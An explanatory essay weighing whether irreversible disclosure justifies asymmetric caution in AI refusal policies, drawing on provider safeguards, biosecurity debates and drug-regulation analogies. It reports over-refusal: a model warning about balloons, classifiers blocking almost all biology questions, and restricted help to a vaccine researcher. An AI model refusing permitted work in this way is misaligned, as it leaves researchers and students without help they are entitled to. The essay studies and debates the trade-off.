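# Whether irreversible disclosure justifies asymmetric caution in AI refusal policy

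## How AI systems refuse, and why an answer cannot be taken back

A refusal policy is the set of rules and technical controls a company uses to decide which requests its AI system will decline. These policies are strictest on subjects where a good answer could help someone do great damage, such as dangerous pathogens, explosives and attacks on computer systems. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce new text.

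When an AI system gives a dangerous answer to someone who means harm, nobody can take the answer back, whereas a student it wrongly refuses can often get help later, from the same system or from a library. Some people conclude from this difference that AI systems should practise asymmetric caution, which means accepting many wrongful refusals to avoid one harmful answer. Others reply that nearly everyone who asks has a legitimate purpose, and that refusals also do harm, some of it permanent.

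### Where a request can stop

One safeguard is part of the model. After the model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on sample requests paired with the responses it should give, some of which are refusals. The model then produces "I can't help with that" the same way it produces a recipe or a poem, without any outside system.

The developer usually works from a written standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, rules out detailed, actionable steps toward illegal or dangerous acts, and names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in particular. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out instructions and calculations that would raise the risk. For example, it should confirm that the US government regulates the Ebola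 virus as a dangerous agent but decline to explain how to multiply a pathogen.

However, training on example refusals can lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of this problem to the stock apology in those examples. The researchers separated the apology from the reason given for refusing, and found that the apology made models rely more on surface cues in a request and less on its meaning. One model trained on both parts responded to a harmless question about balloons by saying that it could not explain anything that might cause harm, and added a reminder to handle balloons with caution. Models trained on the reasons alone made the fewest such mistakes when the researchers also applied existing corrective methods.

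A second safeguard, the classifier, sits outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that detect requests for hazardous biology tasks and harmful outputs from the model. Anthropic writes rules for what counts as hazardous, then trains the classifier on data prepared from those rules. The checks run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they also cover everything the model reads along the way, including web search results and files, so a user can set one off with content they never typed. A classifier can also fire halfway through an answer, after the system has already sent the user some of the text.

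What happens to a flagged request depends on its subject. Flagged biology requests to Fable usually fall back to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers with a notice that the model has been switched. Anthropic sends flagged requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and blocks some requests with no fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. It also fits the safeguards to each model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers like Fable's because its abilities have grown, while Opus 5 answers biology questions without any fallback because Anthropic judges it weaker at the long, original research tasks that carry the most risk.

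A fallback leaves the user better off than a refusal because they still get some answer, but how much better off depends on the user. Someone asking about a blood test may never notice the fallback, whereas Anthropic itself said in August 2026 that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A trained refusal and a classifier's block can look much alike to a user, but anyone who studies refusals has to tell them apart, because a developer must retrain the model to change a trained refusal but can adjust a classifier separately. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle hacking tasks with both defensive and offensive uses, therefore checks first whether the provider stopped the response, including through a content filter or fallback, and then whether the model explicitly refused.

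### Dual-use requests and the two errors

These refusal mechanisms are controversial mainly because many dangerous requests do not look dangerous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project, or building a bomb. Such a request is called dual-use because its answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

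Many requests in biology could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions know this and present their tasks as ordinary research. The model has only the conversation to judge from. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

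Two errors follow. If the system turns away the person who wants to light fireworks, that is a false positive: it has refused a legitimate request. If it gives the bomb-maker a full answer, that is a false negative: it has answered a harmful one. When both people type the same words and the system can only comply or refuse, it must treat them alike, and so it is bound to make one error or the other. (A system can escape the dilemma in part by giving a safe completion, an answer without the hazardous detail, or by granting verified access to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.)

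Providers already strike different balances on different subjects. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for, and concedes that a thief could ask the same question and use the answer. It regards that as human misuse and may respond by acting against the user's account. This policy tolerates false negatives, which is easy to defend when the loss is some stolen stock.

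By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because it thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. This margin builds asymmetric caution into the classifier, and someone has to decide how wide to make it.

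### What cannot be reversed

Arguments for caution often depend on the word "irreversible", which can refer to the information, the harm someone does with it, or the policy that allowed its release.

Once an AI system gives an answer, the text is on the reader's device, and the reader can save, print, learn or forward it without the provider's knowledge. The provider still has considerable control over its own accounts and models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions disabling an account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a safeguard behind the trained refusals and the classifiers, and describes a stricter boundary for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. A provider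 can also retrain the model so that it never gives that answer again. These measures all act on later requests. They may well keep a wrongdoer from getting the rest of what he needs, which is valuable, but they do not remove the copy he already has. Irreversible disclosure means giving out information that cannot be recalled in this way.

Under the *Model Spec*, a model that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or deleting files, should prefer steps that it can undo, make backups and try a dry run. An answer cannot be undone, however, because the reader cannot be made to unlearn it.

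An AI system cannot take back any answer it gives, so irreversibility alone cannot determine which requests it should refuse. Irreversibility also matters little when the reader already has the information. OpenAI lets its models translate or summarise otherwise restricted material that the user supplies, reasoning that someone who already has the material gains very little from the help.

An answer that cannot be taken back may lead to harm that can be undone, such as the theft of goods a shop can replace, or to harm that cannot, such as deaths in an epidemic. It may also lead to no harm, because some time usually passes between the disclosure and the harm, and the plan may fail in that time if the reader lacks the skill or equipment or the police intervene. Refusals can also do irreversible harm. If a doctor fails to get an urgent answer in time, the patient is not helped when the system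 becomes more permissive a month later.

Finally, the policy is usually easy to change. About two months after Fable's launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and reported about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since 2024, most recently in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that it would keep adjusting the safeguards. The main exception is a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. It cannot retrain the copies on other people's machines, so its policy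 is nearly as hard to take back as an answer.

A policy change affects only later requests, so it corrects excessive strictness better than excessive laxity. If a provider has been too strict for two months and loosens its rules, most of the people it turned away can ask again. If it has been too lax, tightening the rules does not retract the answers it has already given. Starting strict therefore keeps a choice open in a way that starting lax does not, an advantage that economists call option value. But the people turned away still lose two months, and in some cases more than that, and loosening the rules later does not undo the loss.

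### Counting errors across every request

An AI provider has to set refusal policy for all its users, not one conversation at a time. OpenAI, which speaks of "hundreds of millions of users", describes written policies in its account of the Model Spec as a way of compressing many judgment calls into guidance that treats similar requests similarly. It adds that some edge cases show up only at scale. A refusal threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the system declines to answer, is a rule of this kind. Whoever sets it has to count the errors across everyone who will send a request near the threshold.

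Suppose a provider receives ten million legitimate biology questions in a month, and 20 harmful ones. At its present threshold, the system blocks 1 percent of the legitimate questions and answers 10 percent of the harmful ones, which makes 100,000 false positives and 2 false negatives. The provider then lowers the threshold, so the system refuses on less suspicion. It now blocks 3 percent of the legitimate questions and answers 5 percent of the harmful ones, which makes 300,000 false positives and 1 false negative. The extra caution prevents one harmful answer and causes 200,000 more wrongful refusals.

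The threshold should depend on how many wrongful refusals the final tightening added for each additional harmful request it stopped. Under the stricter rule, the system wrongly refuses 300,000 requests and stops 19 harmful ones, an average of roughly 16,000 wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped. That average understates the effect of the final tightening, which added about twelve times as many wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request it stopped.

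Counting errors doesn't show how much harm each one does. A fallback on a homework question and a refusal that stalls a drug project each count as one false positive, and a single false negative can reach many readers once somebody copies the answer. A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic likewise credited its August update partly to a classifier that had become better at discerning subtle differences. But as long as some harmful requests look just like legitimate ones, the provider still has to choose which kind of error to risk more often.

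Measurement alone does not determine where to set the threshold for refusal. *CyberDualEval* checks whether a model refuses more often as the task comes closer to a usable weapon, but it does not impose a single correct threshold. A model can pass whether it refuses a great deal or very little.

Let *k* be the number of additional false positives that a provider should accept to prevent one additional false negative. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would set *k* at 1 and so reject the stricter threshold in the invented example. Accepting that threshold requires a *k* of at least 200,000. The remaining question is whether the fact that nobody can recall an answer justifies a *k* far above 1, and if so, how far. The size of the possible harm would raise *k* even if providers could recall every answer, so a defender of asymmetric caution who appeals to irreversible disclosure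 has to show how much irreversibility raises *k* further.

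## The case for erring toward refusal

Someone who wants a provider to accept a great many wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it avoids can argue as follows.

1. Once an AI system has given an answer, the provider cannot recall it.
2. The person who receives the answer can pass copies to people the provider knows nothing about.
3. On a few subjects, the worst thing anyone could do with an answer would kill a very large number of people.
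4. A provider can correct a wrongful refusal. It can loosen its rules, and the person it turned away can ask again or get help elsewhere.
5. Therefore, on those subjects, the provider should refuse on fairly slight suspicion, even though most of the people it refuses will have legitimate purposes.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the other three hold on almost any subject. If the worst outcome were a shop losing some stock, nobody would refuse 200,000 more honest requests in order to stop one thief.

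Irreversible disclosure plays a smaller part in the argument. Because the provider can't take back what it discloses, it has to decide with whatever it knows when the request arrives. That matters a great deal if a mistake could be catastrophic, and very little otherwise.

### Harm from true information

The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard, which he defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls it an enemy hazard when learning the information makes an opponent more dangerous.

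Bostrom also sorted hazards by what people pass on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent information, even if it is already public. A person looking for a way to do harm must search through a vast number of options, and a hint about which are promising shortens the search.

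A refusal policy that permits neutral facts and withholds instructions, as OpenAI's does, guards mainly against data hazards and less against attention hazards. For example, an AI system that ranked published methods by how well they would work could help a wrongdoer considerably without revealing anything secret.

Bostrom catalogued harms and left it to others to weigh them against the benefits; he did not conclude that people should generally withhold hazardous information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Suppression can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. There is also a "norm hazard", in which convenient exceptions may wear away the habit of seeking and reporting the truth. A defender of asymmetric caution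 can accept all of this, because the argument for such caution concerns only a few subjects with extreme stakes. Bostrom held that even very unlikely catastrophes can deserve substantial concern on those subjects.

### Publication as a one-way step

Biologists have argued about irreversible disclosure for decades, mostly in connection with scientific journals. Esvelt (2018) wrote *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* in response to a laboratory assembling horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible, but news coverage explained the implications to people who would never have made the connection. Esvelt warned that it takes "just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" such a hazard. Each later citation makes the details a little easier to find, so Esvelt left citations out of the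 paragraph on hazards that are already public.

A US advisory board had tried to act earlier. After two research teams made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals, the board recommended that journals publish the papers in incomplete form. Grant reported in *The Scientist* that the board feared the full details could help terrorists. The Independent's *Leading article* urged the board to err on the side of caution because "the genie, once out of the bottle, is impossible to recapture". That is a good statement of the first premise, but it does not cover how likely misuse is or what other scientists would lose without the details.

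Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give a better reason for caution in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argue that uncertainty about how hazardous a piece of information is should usually make people more careful, because underestimating the hazard has larger consequences than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable. On this view, a provider that starts with a strict policy should also try to find out whether the strictness is necessary.

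According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*, journal editors have almost always chosen full publication for papers that could help someone make a virus more dangerous, usually after asking for more detail on safety and security. But this record is weak evidence against caution, because the editors had few alternatives. A 1985 US directive left fundamental research either open or classified.

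The second premise is weaker for AI systems than for journals, because an AI answer reaches only one person, and someone who is planning an attack has good reason not to forward it. But a system that answers a question for one user will probably answer it for others who ask in the same way, so a policy of answering is close to publication, except that the provider can end the policy.

### Many attempts

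A further argument for caution is that a wrongdoer needs to succeed only once. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks what happens if one scientist out of 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. Even if each of the 100 has only a 1 percent chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical provider that receives 20 harmful requests a month. At its looser threshold, it has a 10 percent chance of answering each request, so the chance that it answers at least one in a month is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The stricter threshold lowers the chance for each request to 5 percent and the monthly chance to 64 percent. Over a year, with 240 harmful requests, the provider is almost certain to answer at least one under either threshold.

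If a single answer were enough to cause a catastrophe, the stricter threshold would achieve almost nothing. To keep the chance of giving any harmful answer in a year to 10 percent, the system could answer no more than about one in 2,300 harmful requests.

Most harmful answers probably never lead to an attack, because the person lacks the skill or the materials, or gives up. Suppose that each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack. The yearly risk is then about 0.24 percent under the looser threshold and 0.12 percent under the stricter one, so halving the number of harmful answers halves the risk. The argument from many attempts is therefore a stronger reason for a moderate tightening when each harmful answer is unlikely to end in disaster than when any one of them would be enough.

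Lewis's 100 scientists are also like 100 AI developers, each with its own refusal policy. A determined person can use the most permissive developer's model, so one company's strict policy achieves less when equally capable competitors are lax.

### Disguised purposes

People who mean harm tend to present their requests as ordinary research, so refusing only openly suspicious requests will mainly stop careless people. Defenders of caution conclude that a provider should set its threshold for refusal well below the point where a request looks dangerous.

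This conclusion depends on the disguise being imperfect, since if the wrongdoer and the student send identical words, the system has to refuse both or neither. Caution helps when the disguise leaves traces, such as an odd combination of topics or an interest in details that the supposed project does not need.

Refusals also do more to stop unsophisticated wrongdoers than sophisticated ones. Lewis and colleagues distinguish a few highly sophisticated wrongdoers, who probably already know an easily discovered hazard or could find it themselves, from a large number of unsophisticated ones, many of whom would never discover it alone. The unsophisticated group needs the help more and is probably also worse at disguising what it wants than, say, a skilled microbiologist with a convincing cover story.

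### People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike the user who asks an AI system about pathogens, the people who would die in an epidemic did not choose to use the system and do not benefit from its answer. Many people think it is worse to expose others to danger without their consent than to deny someone a service. On that view, a provider should give the possible victims more weight than a simple count of gains and losses would.

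Esvelt raises a similar concern about science, arguing that current research practice leaves society "increasingly vulnerable to unilateral actions by a few" and that people deserve a say in decisions that will affect them. AI companies make such a decision when they set a refusal threshold, because they choose how much risk everyone else will bear.

But wrongful refusals also affect third parties. If a refusal delays a vaccine or a drug, the patients who wait longer did not agree to the delay. The fact that victims of a harmful disclosure did not consent therefore does not settle the matter, although the two groups may differ greatly in size.

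A right to be consulted can also favour openness. Esvelt invoked it in discussing gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations, and concluded that scientists should publish their research plans early because the results would alter shared ecosystems. For AI systems, the third-party argument is probably a better reason to give the public some influence over the refusal threshold than to set it at any particular level.

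### "We can't rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. These included classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards if a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had reached that level.

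Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company worried that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they could make alone. In company trials, the model had outperformed both Google search and earlier models at helping novices plan such a weapon. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", Kaplan said, but it was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk, so it wanted to "bias towards caution".

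Kaplan's other reasons match the third and fourth premises. He said that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions, and he acknowledged that a single bad actor slipping through could cause enormous damage. Anthropic could go back to the looser standard if further testing showed that the model did not need the stricter one.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the possibility that AI would help individuals obtain and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Anthropic did not think anyone could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics or confidently estimate the expected damage. In September of that year, the company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged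 that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large the danger was.

This reasoning shifts the burden of proof, because Anthropic would have had to show that the model was safe enough before leaving the restrictions off, but could impose them without showing that it was dangerous. That is a reasonable rule when the possible loss is enormous and the tests are crude. It resembles the version of the precautionary principle that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Their version forbids postponing protection when delay may have irreversible consequences.

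But "we can't rule it out" is a poor guide to how strict the safeguards should be. It is true of both a 1 in 10 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk, and it becomes easier to say as models grow more capable. Anthropic needed some other way to limit its caution, so it rejected extraordinarily restrictive measures whose drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits. Yet without even a rough estimate of the benefits, it is hard to tell when the drawbacks are disproportionate.

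*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers and governments define levels of risk they will not tolerate, build in margins of safety for errors in estimating risk, and err on the side of safety when data are scarce. Its thresholds concern the risks of a model as a whole, so a company could follow the recommendation without refusing more questions, for example by checking users' identities or watching for suspicious accounts.

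### Difficulty of reversal in the EU code

European policymakers also treat irreversibility as relevant to AI risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter describes how developers should identify "systemic" risks, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

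An appendix separates the essential characteristics of systemic risks from the contributing ones. A systemic risk must be specific to highly advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" is only a contributing characteristic, as is "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few actors or events can do disproportionate damage. A risk can therefore count as systemic even if the harm is reversible.

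The code defines irreversibility as lasting change after a risk has materialised, such as damage that would take extraordinary effort to repair. This definition concerns irreversible harm, so it does not support the first premise, which is about irreversible disclosure. The code better supports the third premise, because developers who sign it must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors.

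Signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. But the code encourages them to develop targeted methods, such as reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A developer could cite the code to support a cautious threshold, but would struggle to use it to defend a careless one that blocked ordinary medicine.

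### Libraries and textbooks

The argument for caution seems to justify too many restrictions. A library cannot make a reader forget a microbiology textbook, the reader can copy the pages, and some reader might one day use them to do terrible harm. Yet librarians do not question borrowers about their motives, and few people want them to.

Defenders of caution reply that the argument covers only narrow categories of information in which misuse could be extremely severe. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, for example, targeted help with long, complete weapons projects that went beyond what people could do without language models. They did not aim to keep people from learning a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons that could kill people but would be unlikely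 to cause a pandemic.

Severity alone does not exempt libraries, though, because some public information falls into the most severe categories. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of many extremely dangerous pathogens were already in the public domain. To restrict an AI system but not a textbook, the defender has to add the premise, missing from the original argument, that the AI's answer gives a wrongdoer something the textbook does not. Lewis and colleagues apply a similar test when they reserve the highest level of risk for information that adds significantly to what is already widely available.

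Anthropic supports that extra premise by arguing that an AI system can act as an assistant. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A capable model might pick out the reliable sources and diagnose what went wrong. This is a plausible difference between a chatbot and a book, but how much it helps a wrongdoer has to be tested by experiment.

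Narrow categories are also hard to draw in biology. Lewis and colleagues find no "bright lines" around information that could only be used for harm. Even knowledge of how a common medicine works could help someone make a pathogen resistant to it. They cite US rules on dual-use research, which applied only to work that fell under one of seven types of experiment and used an agent on an official list. Such rules are clear, but they could easily miss hazardous work.

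Withholding information can do harm even within a narrow category. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the secrecy severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Withholding the sequence also made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

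Lewis and colleagues thought that at least limited disclosure may have been better on balance in that case, since the toxin was a possible weapon of terror but unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. They were more cautious about an Australian experiment in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because a similar change to smallpox could threaten civilisation. Any list of dangerous organisms and toxins would cover the agents in both cases in some form. The reply to the library objection therefore works better if "severe" refers to the worst outcome someone could plausibly cause with the information, rather than to the name of the agent.

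A system meant to block a narrow category of requests may still refuse far more than that category. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, for example, blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped they could be tuned over time (Fortune, 2026). A provider that defends strict classifiers by citing a few catastrophic uses also has to justify blocking ordinary questions.

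## The case against a standing preference for refusal

Critics of asymmetric caution argue that withholding help can be as irreversible as disclosing information. Defenders say that a provider can correct a wrongful refusal, but critics reply that changing the rule doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If a strict classifier slows a vaccine project by three months, retraining it later does nothing for the people who caught the disease and died during the delay. In such cases, caution trades one permanent loss for another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this objection against precaution in general.

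Some critics think providers should give up the preference for refusal altogether. Others would keep it for a few kinds of help that could lead to catastrophe, and object only to extending it to ordinary biology. Both groups make largely the same arguments.

### Deaths from delay

Governments have faced a similar choice over new medicines for decades. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. The agency can make an error of commission by approving a drug that kills people, or an error of omission by keeping out a drug that would have saved lives.

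Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries far too much about errors of commission. They weight each death a drug causes by *w* and each death it prevents by 1. Someone with a *w* of 1.5 would only just accept a drug that had a 15 percent chance of saving his life and a 10 percent chance of killing him, because 10 × 1.5 = 15. They set *w* at 1, so that a patient picks the option with the best chance of survival. When Zeckhauser's wife had breast cancer, her doctors were wary of a bone marrow transplant because the procedure itself killed 4 percent of patients. When pressed, they guessed it might raise her chance of survival by 10 percent. The couple accepted the net gain of 6 percent, and she recovered.

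A critic who sets *w* at 1 can still accept a very large *k*, the number of extra wrongful refusals worth tolerating to prevent one more harmful answer. This is because *w* compares deaths with deaths, while *k* compares wrongful refusals with harmful answers, and most refused requests are not matters of life and death.

*Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* gives a rough estimate of the harm delay can do. About 20 months passed between the first detailed trial report on bevacizumab, a drug for bowel cancer, and its approval in Europe in January 2005. The calculation assumes that a tenth of Europe's 258,000 new patients each year could have taken the drug and that each would have lived about four months longer. On those assumptions, 43,000 patients lost a total of roughly 14,000 years of life over the 20 months. The true loss was probably smaller, since not every eligible patient would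 have received the drug on the day the trial was reported.

Nobody can name the patients who die because regulators delay or reject an effective drug. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok places them in an "invisible graveyard". He draws on an analysis by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo of how much risk of approving an ineffective treatment a clinical trial should allow. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm from each disease against the harm from bad treatment. They put the best limit at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, because patients have so little to lose, and at 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard. Their method therefore counts against a standing preference for approval as well as one for refusal.

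The history of drug regulation only partly supports the critics. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that a 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs work had slowed new treatments without measurably improving safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* acknowledges that the FDA's defenders point to thalidomide in response. Companies sold this sedative in more than 40 countries before anyone linked it to severe birth defects, but the FDA had not approved it. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the agency also roughly halved its median review times between 1993 and 2003, and American patients no longer clearly wait longer on average than patients in other countries.

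### Where drugs and answers differ

The comparison with drug approval is apt in that the FDA and an AI provider both make decisions whose worst effects may fall on people they never meet. It fits less well on how mistakes get corrected. Tabarrok argues that bad approvals get corrected because doctors keep observing a drug after it goes on sale, whereas a rejected drug is rarely reconsidered.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser use this to argue for trying uncertain treatments. Suppose a patient needs treatment in two successive periods. One treatment works half the time. The other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent, so it also works half the time on average. The patient should try the uncertain treatment first, keep it if it works and otherwise switch. That gives about 1.08 healthy periods on average, compared with 1 for using the familiar treatment twice. The gain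 is option value, and it favours approval because the patient can switch and the agency can withdraw the drug.

An AI provider cannot withdraw an answer, so option value favours starting with a strict refusal policy. The provider also learns less by answering than the FDA learns by approving a drug, since it seldom finds out what a user did with the information. The comparison with drug approval is weakest here, although approvals are less reversible in practice than they sound. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined how long regulators and companies took to withdraw drugs to which deaths had been attributed, and withdrawal cannot reverse deaths that have already occurred.

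The worst cases also differ in scale. An unsafe drug mainly harms the people who take it. Anthropic argues that an attack with a virus is qualitatively different from one with a more local weapon, because its effects could spread far beyond the first target.

Finally, a rejected drug is unavailable to nearly everyone in the country, while a researcher whose question an AI system refuses can read the literature or ask a colleague. Most refusals probably delay no treatment at all. One fierce critic of Anthropic even supplies a reason to think so. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that medical progress depends on slow experiments, which no amount of intelligence can bypass. If that is right, a refused question costs medicine less time than other critics suggest. (The same bottleneck should slow down a would-be attacker.)

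The loss from wrongful refusals grows as models improve. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists faster drug discovery and better design of mRNA medicines among the benefits of combining AI with biology. A provider that believes its model will transform medicine cannot also treat wrongful refusals to medical researchers as trivial.

### A request without its context

Asymmetric caution requires a system to estimate how risky a request is. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this is difficult because whether help is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or file. The email may look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the criminal never gives the model the malicious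 page behind the link, so a developer couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

Critics of a standing preference for refusal apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. A would-be attacker has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting himself, and then spread the result. Most of his questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure of never helping him, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Anthropic came close to such a policy when it launched Fable.

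In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the remedy of telling the model more about its users. Wide access to someone's personal data could help a model judge their intentions, but it would violate the security principle that a system should have no more access than it needs, and it would give thieves a new way to steal the data. They would rather put the main defences "downstream", close to where an attacker does the damage. Email filters, for example, catch phishing messages regardless of who or what wrote them. In biology, similar defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which also work against attackers who never use AI.

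Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is easier to detect misuse afterwards, when an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, than to judge each query as it arrives. The answer has already been disclosed by then, but finding the account a week later may be soon enough if the attacker still needs months to act on it.

Defenders can argue more convincingly that missing context is a matter of degree. A classifier can read the whole conversation and any files the user adds, and some requests make little sense outside a weapons project. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

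The downstream defences also have gaps. According to the Belfer Center, DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market, and outbreak detection is still too reactive. A provider that relaxes its refusals because others should be checking DNA orders is relying on checks that may not happen. Anthropic adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers that once protected the public.

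Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the information bioterrorists want is "readily available on the internet". Models have improved greatly since then. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Fable could give a would-be weapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows that missing context cannot settle where the threshold for refusal should be. A model asked for a sexual image of an adult cannot determine whether that person consented. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor consider a blanket refusal to make nude images a worthwhile trade-off, unlike a blanket refusal to write emails, because they weigh the harm of wrongly refusing against the harm of wrongly complying. By the same logic, someone who thinks a model should help with bioengineering has to show that the benefits outweigh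 the possible harm, not just that the model cannot determine the user's purpose.

### Refused users go elsewhere

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a researcher who, in 2026, answered a call from the Nigerian government for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher asked three AI systems for help with the design. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while DeepSeek, a Chinese system, gave substantially more. The researcher is now ready to prepare the design for testing, but wondered whether the safeguards reduce biological risk or "just send users to another system" with a different threshold.

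Open-weight models make this problem worse because anyone can download and run them without a provider watching. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* describes safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that publicly available capabilities trail the best models by "at most a few months". Critics conclude that refusals are certain to hurt honest users and provide only partial, temporary protection.

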